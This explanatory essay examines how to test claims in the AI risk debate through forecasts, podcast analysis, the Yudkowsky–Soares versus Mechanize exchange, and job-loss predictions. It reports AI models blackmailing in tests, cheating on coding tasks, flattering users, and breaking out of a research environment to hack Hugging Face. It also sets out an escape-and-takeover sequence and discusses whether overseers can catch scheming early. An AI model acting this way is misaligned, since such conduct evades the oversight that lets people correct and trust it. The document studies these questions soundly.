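The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who forecast AI repeatedly, which should show who revises and when. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, reported a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that it arrives this century, and the definition is demanding, since AI must beat nearly all professionals at almost every kind of mental work. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but now their median was slightly earlier. The questions and the people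 differ, so this is only a hint that superforecasters learned from their mistakes. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is still underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast from the safety side. When Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for the events in the story, though their median dates were later. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, and that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something that happens after two years in the scenario would take about three.

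The AI 2027 forecasters were grading their own work, so outside criticism matters more. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model behind their dates. One of its curves reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, so the model hardly used evidence about present-day AI. The forecasters conceded some of the errors, and at the end of 2025 they published a new model with later dates. In April 2026, after AI systems had improved quickly at long tasks, they moved their dates earlier again. Motivated forecasters would usually find reasons to revise in one direction, so revisions in both directions are a good sign, although they don't make the latest dates correct.

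Few other prominent people in the debate have published forecasts in such detail, but several have said something that time can test.

| | Claim | Result so far | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still need radiologists | Said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Not true of the whole industry by that September | Said it had come true in much of Anthropic |
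| Yann LeCun | January 2022: a model trained on text won't learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Chatbots could soon answer the question | Still says language models can't reach human-level intelligence |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024: AI won't manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided | |
| Jensen Huang | March 2024: AI will pass any human test within five years | Undecided | |
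| Marc Andreessen | April 2026: AI will bring a "massive jobs boom" | No date or number to check | |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to general intelligence, wants AI regulated, so he isn't an acceleration advocate. LeCun and Huang are closer to that side. Marcus made his forecast as a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and they wrote down the ten tasks in advance.

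Hinton changed his mind most clearly. Until about 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He then said he no longer believed this, and left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. His earlier opinion had been a comfortable one for someone who had spent his life building neural networks. Amodei's response is weaker. His forecast was about code in general, so success at his own company, where people have strong reasons to use its product, only partly supports it.

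LeCun could fairly reply that a chatbot may give the right answer about the table without understanding tables. But then he would need to say what a language model would have to do to prove him wrong, because otherwise no success by a model could count against his claim.

Yudkowsky has made at least two testable claims, though critics often accuse him of avoiding them. In a disagreement with the safety researcher Paul Christiano, he put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16 per cent or more, while Christiano put it at 8. AI did reach that standard, so both forecasts were better than the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, and Yudkowsky's was the best. One successful forecast at 16 per cent is weak evidence about whether his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone is justified. He also has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether humanity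 will still be here in 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if humanity were extinct.

In these examples, safety advocates made more forecasts that anyone could score and revised them more openly. That may be partly because the rationalist community admires people who publish probabilities and admit mistakes. It may also be due to the choice of examples, since nobody has scored all the forecasts made by a fair sample of both camps.

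Some people on the acceleration side give dates for their predictions. Prakash Narayanan, for example, predicted self-improving AI within a year. He would need to define self-improvement, since programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code. If he does, and the year passes without self-improving AI, his listeners can see whether he changes his mind.

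## What the two sides disagree about, and whether their claims can be tested

A forecast can help settle an argument only if the two sides expect different results. Prakash Narayanan and Liron Shapira both expect AI to improve very quickly. If it doesn't, both will have been wrong about the pace, but that won't be much evidence about which of them was right about doom.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly what people like these disagree about. They used language models to analyse what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives.

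### Sorting the arguments of podcast guests

The researchers collected transcripts of 491 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI. They then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest seemed to rely on without stating them. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final decision.

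The models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged the two incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling another clash wouldn't resolve it.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
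|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | Better AI systems are more controllable, which makes them safer | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was so) | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
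| Definitional (what a word covers) | Controlling AI for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | About 5% | About 4% |

The guests discussed present facts at length but seldom disagreed about them. Like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, they disagreed mostly about what AI will do and why. Kunda would expect wishes to influence people's beliefs most on these subjects.

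The models can detect a clash of values when there is one. When guests argued about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the clashes, because some guests thought a machine's company could never count as real friendship, however much better it made people feel. That debate was small, though, so the higher share could be due to chance.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently.

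LeCun expects engineers to build a system as smart as a cat before they build one as smart as a person, and to add safeguards at each step. He says engineers made jet engines safe this way, over decades and without a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI at the same time, so people can use the good systems against any that go rogue.

Yampolskiy compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. The task would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while it modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. Programmers usually fix a bug after it has done some damage, which would be impossible if the bug had killed everyone.

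The models identified seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and classified three as fundamental: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good systems could undo the harm done by rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. In their analysis, the other four would disappear if the two men agreed on the first of these three.

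That last judgement looks wrong. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve gradually and still think that no software will stay free of bugs for a century, because his argument is about how long control has to last. The two conclusions probably don't conflict either. Someone could think, as most people do about flying, that the risk is manageable even though nobody can guarantee safety for ever.

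Koçak and colleagues' human check would not have caught either problem. Two doctoral students worked out the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. When they repeated the exercise on new output in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they checked only whether the models had represented each speaker's reasoning accurately. The percentages in the table are rough because they also depend on how the models compared one speaker with another.

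The guests are also an unusual group, because one host chose them all and people from science and technology dominate the podcast. The study covers only what they said in public and makes no claim to know why they said it. Values may matter more in private. Jasmine Sun's contact who worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge might not have said so on a podcast with millions of listeners.

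### How people protect a theory from evidence

Koçak and colleagues also used the models to compare Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky. One root of the two men's disagreement was whether the case for doom can be tested. Andreessen told Fridman that it contains no testable hypothesis and is closer to religion than to science. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet, moves to unmonitored computers and improves itself there. The researchers acknowledge that their five types do not include a separate one for disputes about what should count as evidence.

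Andreessen's standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A single black swan contradicts the theory that all swans are white. Popper saw that a believer can always explain away the contradiction, for instance by saying that the black bird isn't a swan. He wrote that "every theory can be 'immunized'" against criticism, and that scientists therefore have to rule out at least some ways of immunizing theories (quoted in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021).

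*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) defines an immunising strategy as an argument that believers bring in from outside a theory to shield it from evidence or criticism. It calls the shield a defence mechanism when it is part of the theory itself. Conspiracy theories have such a mechanism, because believers expect the conspirators to have destroyed the evidence.

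One strategy they describe is switching between versions of a theory. A speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when somebody attacks it, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this strategy after the motte and bailey, a medieval castle whose occupants could retreat from a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend to a stone tower that was safer but unpleasant to live in.

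The examples in this table are invented, but people on both sides of the AI debate will probably recognise them.

| Sign of protection | Safety version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat to a modest claim | "AI will kill us all" becomes "you can't rule it out" | "AI is safe" becomes "every technology has some risks" |
| Missing evidence counts in the theory's favour | The model behaves well because it is hiding its goals | The benefits haven't arrived because regulators are holding them back |
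| Each failure gets an excuse that leads to no new prediction | The dangerous model is always the next one | The next version will fix it |
| The theory explains why critics reject it | They can't face the thought of dying | They are full of resentment |

None of these signs proves that a theory is false, and scientists sometimes rescue a theory for good reasons. Astronomers twice defended Newton's laws by proposing an undiscovered planet, and both proposals were respectable because observers could check them by looking in a predicted place. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted, and astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. They searched for decades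 without finding it, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

### The book and the Mechanize essay

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

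Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing a language model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the result. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win, and that these wants won't match what its makers intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would have little reason to keep humans around and would win any fight against them.

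They add that engineers would get only one try. Engineers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is powerful enough, a single failure would leave no one alive to correct it. Methods tested on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time on a strong one.

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, published a reply titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Mechanize profits from faster AI and MIRI's donors fund its warnings, but anyone can check the arguments both sides have published. The founders want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, and they complain that the book offers parables instead. They say they aren't asking to see a murderous superintelligence before they believe in one.

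Barnett and colleagues found the closest thing to such evidence in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including Anthropic's Claude blackmailing people in tests and cheating on programming tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say we would expect this behaviour if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the list supports the opposite conclusion, because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours.

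Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely or never catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that we can learn little from a chatbot's friendliness, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. People could share cookies for many reasons, they argue, but nobody should believe the reason is murder without specific evidence.

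These complaints conflict, because if the good behaviour of today's chatbots counts against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the plain version of the theory has failed, and that its defenders have retreated to a version that no behaviour could contradict. They do say that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to every surprise by claiming that their theory had allowed for it.

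Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as evidence for alien drives and good behaviour as almost no evidence either way. That can be reasonable, but anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for alien drives has to accept that its absence would have been evidence against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we had a 90 per cent chance of seeing blackmail and cheating by now if AI had alien drives, and a 60 per cent chance if it didn't. Seeing them would multiply the odds of alien drives by 1.5. Not seeing them would have cut the odds to a quarter of what they were (10 per cent divided by 40 per cent).

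### The replies

The LessWrong user S.K. answered the essay almost line by line. He argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. Good behaviour from current models therefore shows little about what a stronger one would do. This is a fair reply to the essay's cookie analogy, because an ordinary colleague is already able to poison the office and chooses not to.

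But it applies only to a patient AI that knows its own limits. A hostile AI would probably go through a stage at which it could scheme but not avoid getting caught. Good behaviour during that stage would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, and a growing number of failed attempts at scheming would be evidence for them.

S.K. also thinks some current behaviour is alien. For instance, several chatbots write obsessively about spirals, and nobody has fully explained why. Grok began calling itself MechaHitler after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and he says almost no ordinary human would have reacted that way.

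Whether the drives are alien may not matter much. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be a disaster, and wanted the essay to answer the best version of the argument, not just the one in the book. Another reader objected that an improved version without alien preferences would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. When critics of AI safety refute one version of an argument, somebody often offers them another. This resembles a motte and bailey, but here different people hold the different versions, and nobody is obliged to defend someone else's.

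Some readers thought it was silly to demand observations, since the behaviour that worries them would appear only in very capable systems. A valid argument from true premises doesn't need an experiment to confirm its conclusion, but the premises about how training shapes an AI's goals are claims about the world, and people can test them on existing systems.

One disputed premise is the comparison between AI training and evolution. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution could adjust only our genes, which hold little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think this gives engineers much finer control than evolution had. A forum reader replied that engineers don't choose the numbers themselves, but choose a fairly simple measure of success and a rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into a strand of DNA.

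The two sides also disagree about whether there will be only one try at making powerful AI safe. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period, people could find and fix problems. Kraus, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare and takes the danger seriously, agrees that they never explain why they expect a sharp divide between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that can. S.K. replies that people might keep fixing the visible problems and miss a hidden one, as the company in *AI 2027* does. But *AI 2027* is a story, so it can only illustrate how this might happen.

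### Is "it will be fine" any easier to test?

Some safety advocates reply that falsifiability is symmetric. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence will kill everyone and another thinks it won't, but they expect the same events until then. If the first theory is untestable, the second is too, because nothing they observe before then can favour either one. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are left with their priors.

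The two sides' claims aren't equally easy to refute. Critics think nobody can ever disprove a prediction of AI doom, because doom could still come later. They see it as similar to the claim that Jesus will return. Another ordinary day wouldn't refute that claim, but his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't.

That criticism applies more to a vague warning than to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods. If somebody builds one and people are still alive years later, they were wrong. If everyone died, the claim that everything will be fine would be refuted, but nobody would be left to notice. To make their own claim testable, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say in advance what counts as a superintelligence and how long people would have to survive. Otherwise they could always say that the machine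 wasn't clever enough or was waiting to act.

Critics also say that anyone who is nearly certain of the outcome of superintelligence should be able to predict some of the events leading up to it. This doesn't always follow, since anyone can be sure that a beginner will lose to a chess program without being able to predict a single move. But we are sure about chess because the program has already beaten so many people, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

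Betting would force both sides to be specific. Two of the essay's readers on the forum discussed a bet like the one between Yudkowsky and Caplan, in which the optimist would pay first and get back a larger sum years later if the world had not ended. The optimist put the chance of human extinction this century at well under 1 per cent and the chance that the other reader would fail to pay him for ordinary reasons at about 25 per cent, so the terms depended much more on trust between two strangers than on AI.

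### Predictions about the middle of the story

Both sides have made some predictions about the years before superintelligence, although few included dates. The table shows how these predictions stand in late 2026.

| Prediction | Result so far | Does it help to decide between the sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates, about a decade ago: AI will be general and act on its own | Companies sell agents that handle many kinds of task | Hardly, because many optimists expected this too |
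| Yudkowsky and Soares: training will produce drives that nobody intended | Models flatter users and cheat on programming tasks | A little |
| Yudkowsky, on Fridman's podcast: a capable AI will find security flaws and get out | OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face | Somewhat, in his favour |
| Barnett and colleagues: people will see problems while AI is still too weak to take over | People found out about the July attack | Somewhat, in their favour |
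| Barnett and colleagues: people will then correct those problems | Chatbots follow instructions far better than early models did, but later models carried out the July attack | Not yet |
| LeCun: good AI systems will protect people from bad ones | No date | Not yet |

The second prediction is less impressive than it looks, because researchers knew about such failures before MIRI existed. One forum reader cites a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting rewards. Barnett and colleagues also count this kind of failure among the most plausible risks from future AI, so further examples won't settle their argument with Yudkowsky and Soares.

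The attack on Hugging Face matters more. When Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely catch an AI plotting against them, there were few known cases outside artificial tests. The attack came eight months later. It matches the first steps of the sequence Yudkowsky described to Fridman, but not the later ones, in which the AI improves itself unseen and kills everyone. A model could also break out just to finish a task it had been set. And the attack is what we would expect if AI passes through a long stage in which it can cause trouble but can't take over.

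Critics also list forecasting failures. They say that MIRI, in its early writing, expected clever algorithms to produce intelligence, when enormous amounts of computing power turned out to matter a great deal. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily companies could make a capable language model behave in a friendly way.

### "We'll fix problems as they appear"

The acceleration side's main answer is that engineers will make AI safe through trial and error, as they did with cars and planes. As people usually state it, this claim is as hard to refute as Andreessen's belief that technology can solve every material problem, because its defenders can always say that engineers haven't fixed a problem yet.

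Even what the historical record shows depends on how long we are willing to wait for a problem to be fixed. American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, when some doctors were already warning about it, and the United States finished banning it for cars in 1996. In one sense people fixed the problem, but it took about 70 years, and the lead damaged children's brains in the meantime.

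The claim holds only if people notice the problem, it does no irreversible harm first, and the repair removes the cause and not just the symptoms. Researchers can test the first condition by giving a model a hidden goal and asking a separate team to find it. They can test the third by fixing a fault in one model and checking whether it returns in a new situation or in the next, more capable model. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect repairs to stop working as models improve, while Barnett and colleagues should expect them to keep working. If Yudkowsky and Soares say that repairs will fail only at the last step, these experiments can't count against their view.

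Irreversible harm is harder to study, because nobody can run an experiment on a disaster that kills everyone. The best available substitute is to measure how much damage each failure does before somebody stops it, and to check whether that amount is growing. Barnett and colleagues could pick one kind of failure, such as models breaking out of test environments, and name the year by which they expect it to be rare. They would have a reason to doubt that engineers can keep up if more capable models were still breaking out after that year and doing more harm each time.

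## How to assess a claim step by step

Readers usually have only an article or an interview to go on, and perhaps half an hour to decide how much of it to believe. Few can test an AI model for hidden goals or persuade a chief executive to take part in an experiment, but they can look for signs that the speaker is arguing towards a fixed conclusion and, more importantly, check the claim itself.

### Markers of motivated advocacy

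A marker is an observable feature of a claim or speaker that is more likely under motivated advocacy than under inquiry.

| Marker | What it looks like | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven scrutiny | The speaker looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies | The unwelcome result was less plausible, given what the speaker already knew | Find a welcome study with the same flaw and see whether the speaker mentioned it |
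| No stated condition for revision | The speaker never says what would change their mind | Nobody asked | Ask, and write down the answer and the date |
| Shifting definitions | "Safe" or "general intelligence" means something new after a bad result | The old definition was poor | Compare dated statements and see whether each change helps the speaker |
| Silence about contrary evidence | Every fact is true and points the same way | The article was short, or the other evidence is weak | Find the best contrary study and search the speaker's other work for it |
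| Attacks on motive in place of reasons | The speaker explains why opponents believe something, but not why it is false | The speaker gave the reasons elsewhere | Cross out the remarks about motive and read what remains |
| Undisclosed interests | The speaker leaves out shares, a funder or an employer | The speaker forgot, or the publisher has no rule about it | Search company filings, grant lists and the speaker's earlier disclosures |

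Honest people show each of these markers at times, so a single marker should change a reader's opinion only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of motivated speakers and 40 per cent of honest ones never say what would change their minds. If a reader thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either, and the speaker never says this, the reader should raise the chance that the speaker is motivated from 50 to 60 per cent. Several markers together are weaker evidence than they seem, because a short, angry article will probably show four of them at once.

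The evidence is strongest for undisclosed interests. Manufacturers' trials favour the product more often than other trials do, but nobody seems to have shown that hiding the funder widens the gap. Thaler's experiment supports uneven scrutiny, since his subjects trusted welcome messages more than unwelcome ones even though neither contained useful information. There is also some evidence for silence, because the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies. Silence could make even an accurate warning misleading. Kumar and colleagues give a possible example from the AI debate, where they say critics often warn that chatbots spread disinformation but ignore the possibility that chatbots are more accurate than the sources they might replace.

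The other three markers are only plausible. To test them, researchers would have to measure how often honest and motivated speakers show each one, and find an independent way to tell the two groups apart.

### Six steps

1. Restate the claim so that its author would accept it, including any dates, numbers and hedges. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard is that the author should reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
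2. Classify the premises as facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. Records can settle a question of fact, but they can't settle a question of value.
3. Separate argument from testimony. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that more than a decade of working with messy AI systems had made him sceptical of overly theoretical predictions of doom. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replied that Amodei owes people the concrete reasoning behind this. Until he gives it, readers have only his word.
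4. Look for a consequence that somebody could score, with a date and a number. If the claim has none, ask what its author would expect to see first.
5. Check the speaker's record. Include the forecasts that failed, and look at what the speaker said afterwards.
6. Apply the same standard to a claim on the same subject that the reader likes. It helps to choose that claim before starting, because anyone can find an easy one later.

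Several tools can help with these steps, and researchers have tested how well some of them work.

### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass as a human. In 2011, Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against Yudkowsky, proposed a version for political opponents in which each person tries to pass as a believer in the other's views. According to *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, he devised it after the economist Paul Krugman disparaged his libertarian economics. Caplan offered to bet that he could imitate Krugman better than Krugman could imitate him, but Krugman didn't accept.

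Psychologists had tried something similar during the Vietnam War. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 study in which hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements that doves had written for them as too extreme. Hawks also rejected 11 of 40 statements by other hawks, so the 16 rejections alone don't show that doves caricatured them. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by doves.

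In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford asked 600 British people for three reasons in favour of their own position on Brexit, veganism or Covid vaccines, and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation of an opponent's reason passed if people who really held that position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. About 54 per cent of imitations passed on vaccines, 65 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

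These results slightly overstate how well people imitated the other side. The researchers removed insults and changed the imitations into the first person, so "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became "I think I will become magnetic". The standard was also low for vegans. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, so a vegan's imitation passed if non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When the researchers required definite agreement, only 32 per cent of the vegans' imitations passed.

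Passing the test may be weak evidence of open-mindedness. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, but the difference was small on Brexit. On veganism, 70 per cent of those who passed under the stricter standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. People who said they often researched a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

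Americans did well at a harder version of this test. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Jason Dana, Kris Nichols and a co-author asked 902 people to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half of them pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance. Strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did. But 100 words is very little, and a reader commented that anyone can write "I am a Republican". The judges also couldn't ask questions, as the judge could in Turing's version. The results may also depend on the subject, since the same article mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at imitating supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health law.

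Caplan pointed out another weakness in Econlib (2011), which is that some questions require "a keen ear" for a group's current vocabulary. He wrote that he might find it easier to imitate a liberal from the 1930s. In the AI debate, someone who has picked up phrases like "p(doom)" or "techno-capital" could pass without understanding either side's argument.

The test therefore works best as a check on the critic. If an acceleration advocate's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seems absurd to everyone who agrees with the book, the advocate has probably refuted a different argument. Passing the test doesn't show that a person reasons well. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could mostly describe each other's arguments, but their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

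### Bets and disclosure

A bet gives people a reason to say what they really expect. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and three colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Apparently, many people had been giving answers that favored their party without believing them. But Thaler also paid for accuracy, and his subjects still put too much trust in messages they wanted to believe. Money seems to reduce insincere answers more than it reduces sincere bias.

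Bets like the one between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage require both sides to define their terms. A billionaire's bet is weak evidence of what they believe, since they might pay $10,000 just for the publicity. A refusal to bet is also weak evidence, since some people dislike gambling.

Disclosing conflicts of interest has a mixed record. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Listeners can also discount too much. In a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials and trusted the industry-funded ones less, even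 when the methods were rigorous.

Disclosure is still worth requiring, because a rival or a journalist can use it to look for missing results. But a reader who learns that a speaker owns shares in Anthropic doesn't yet know whether any results are missing.

### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A fair restatement has to keep the word "could", but then no outcome would contradict the claim. If we take him to mean that the losses are reasonably likely, the deadline for his prediction is May 2030, and about 18 months have passed since he made it.

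The warning assumes that AI can do junior office work, which is already partly a question of fact. It also depends on two forecasts, that AI will keep improving and that firms will adopt it quickly. Finally, it makes two causal claims, that firms will then hire fewer juniors instead of giving them more to do, and that the people they don't hire will fail to find other work. The terms "entry-level" and "wipe out" also need definitions.

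People can agree that jobs will disappear and still disagree about what follows. Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ on two causal questions: whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the job market will recover without government help. They also differ on values, including whether a change that benefits people on average justifies government action.

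Amodei warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent, but these two claims are hard to reconcile. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so compared with today, 10 per cent unemployment would mean another 10 million people out of work, and 20 per cent would mean another 27 million. If all 27 million losses were half of entry-level office jobs, there would have to be 54 million such jobs, nearly a third of the labour force. To defend the higher figure, Amodei would have to explain how the losses would spread to other workers.

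The unemployment figures don't support him so far. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, gives the American rate as 4.1 per cent, half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment (Fortune, 2026). An employee who publicly contradicts his chief executive deserves some extra trust, although reassurance about jobs could also help a company facing angry voters.

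Suppose a reader initially put the chance that Amodei would be right at 20 per cent. She thinks there was a 50 per cent chance that unemployment would still be low by now if he is right, because the job losses could come late, and a 90 per cent chance if he is wrong. Since unemployment is still low, she should lower her estimate that he is right to about 12 per cent.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of the first half of the warning, because a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. Hiring figures are more relevant, and they give Amodei some support. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* reports that juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires. Total technical hiring rose, but unless it at least tripled, the company hired fewer juniors than before. About a third of its machine-learning managers and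 a fifth of its software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

If AI replaces junior employees, we would expect it to happen first at a company that makes AI. Anthropic is therefore a useful place to look for early signs, but it is not representative of employers in general. Amodei relied on the same unrepresentative sample when he defended his forecast about AI-written code.

The wider figures are harder to interpret. The Miami Herald cites nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, so this is about one in 360. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The newspaper also cites a fall of nearly 50 per cent in the largest technology companies' hiring of new graduates, but the comparison is with hiring before the pandemic, long before AI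 could do much of their work. We can't tell from either figure how many people employers would have hired without AI.

Amodei has kept repeating the warning. In an interview broadcast in November 2025, he again gave a period of one to five years but also said the scale and timing were difficult to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He can make a new forecast, but it shouldn't replace the old one, whose period still ends in May 2030.

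In September 2026 Anthropic set out three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on them under a headline that gave a period of four years. Whether one in five white-collar jobs is more than half of the entry-level ones depends on how many are entry-level. If a quarter are, half of the entry-level jobs would be one in eight white-collar jobs, so the new figure would be more alarming. Anthropic could prevent confusion by saying which occupations it counts and how likely it thinks each level is.

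The same scrutiny applies to Marc Andreessen's prediction of a "massive jobs boom", which has no date. Steady unemployment would be evidence of neither a boom nor a bloodbath. Amodei's forecast is easier to score than Andreessen's. The best test would compare the number of young people in the office jobs most exposed to AI with the number in similar jobs that AI can't do, because a recession would hit both.

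### The claim that delay costs lives

Acceleration advocates often say that slowing AI down would kill people whom it could have cured. About 60 million people die each year and about 8 billion are alive. Let f be the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent and other medicine wouldn't. A year's delay then costs 60 million × f lives, while cutting the risk of extinction by an amount r saves an expected 8 billion × r. The two are equal when

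r = (60 million ÷ 8 billion) × f = 0.75% × f

If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. That threshold falls to 0.075 points if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths.

For someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, like the worrier in the earlier example, a year's delay that lowered it to 19 per cent would be worth it even if AI could cure everything. For the sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent, even a year's delay that removed the whole danger would be worth it only if AI would prevent fewer than 16 per cent of deaths. Jensen Huang sees no such danger by 2030, so for him, reducing it couldn't justify a delay.

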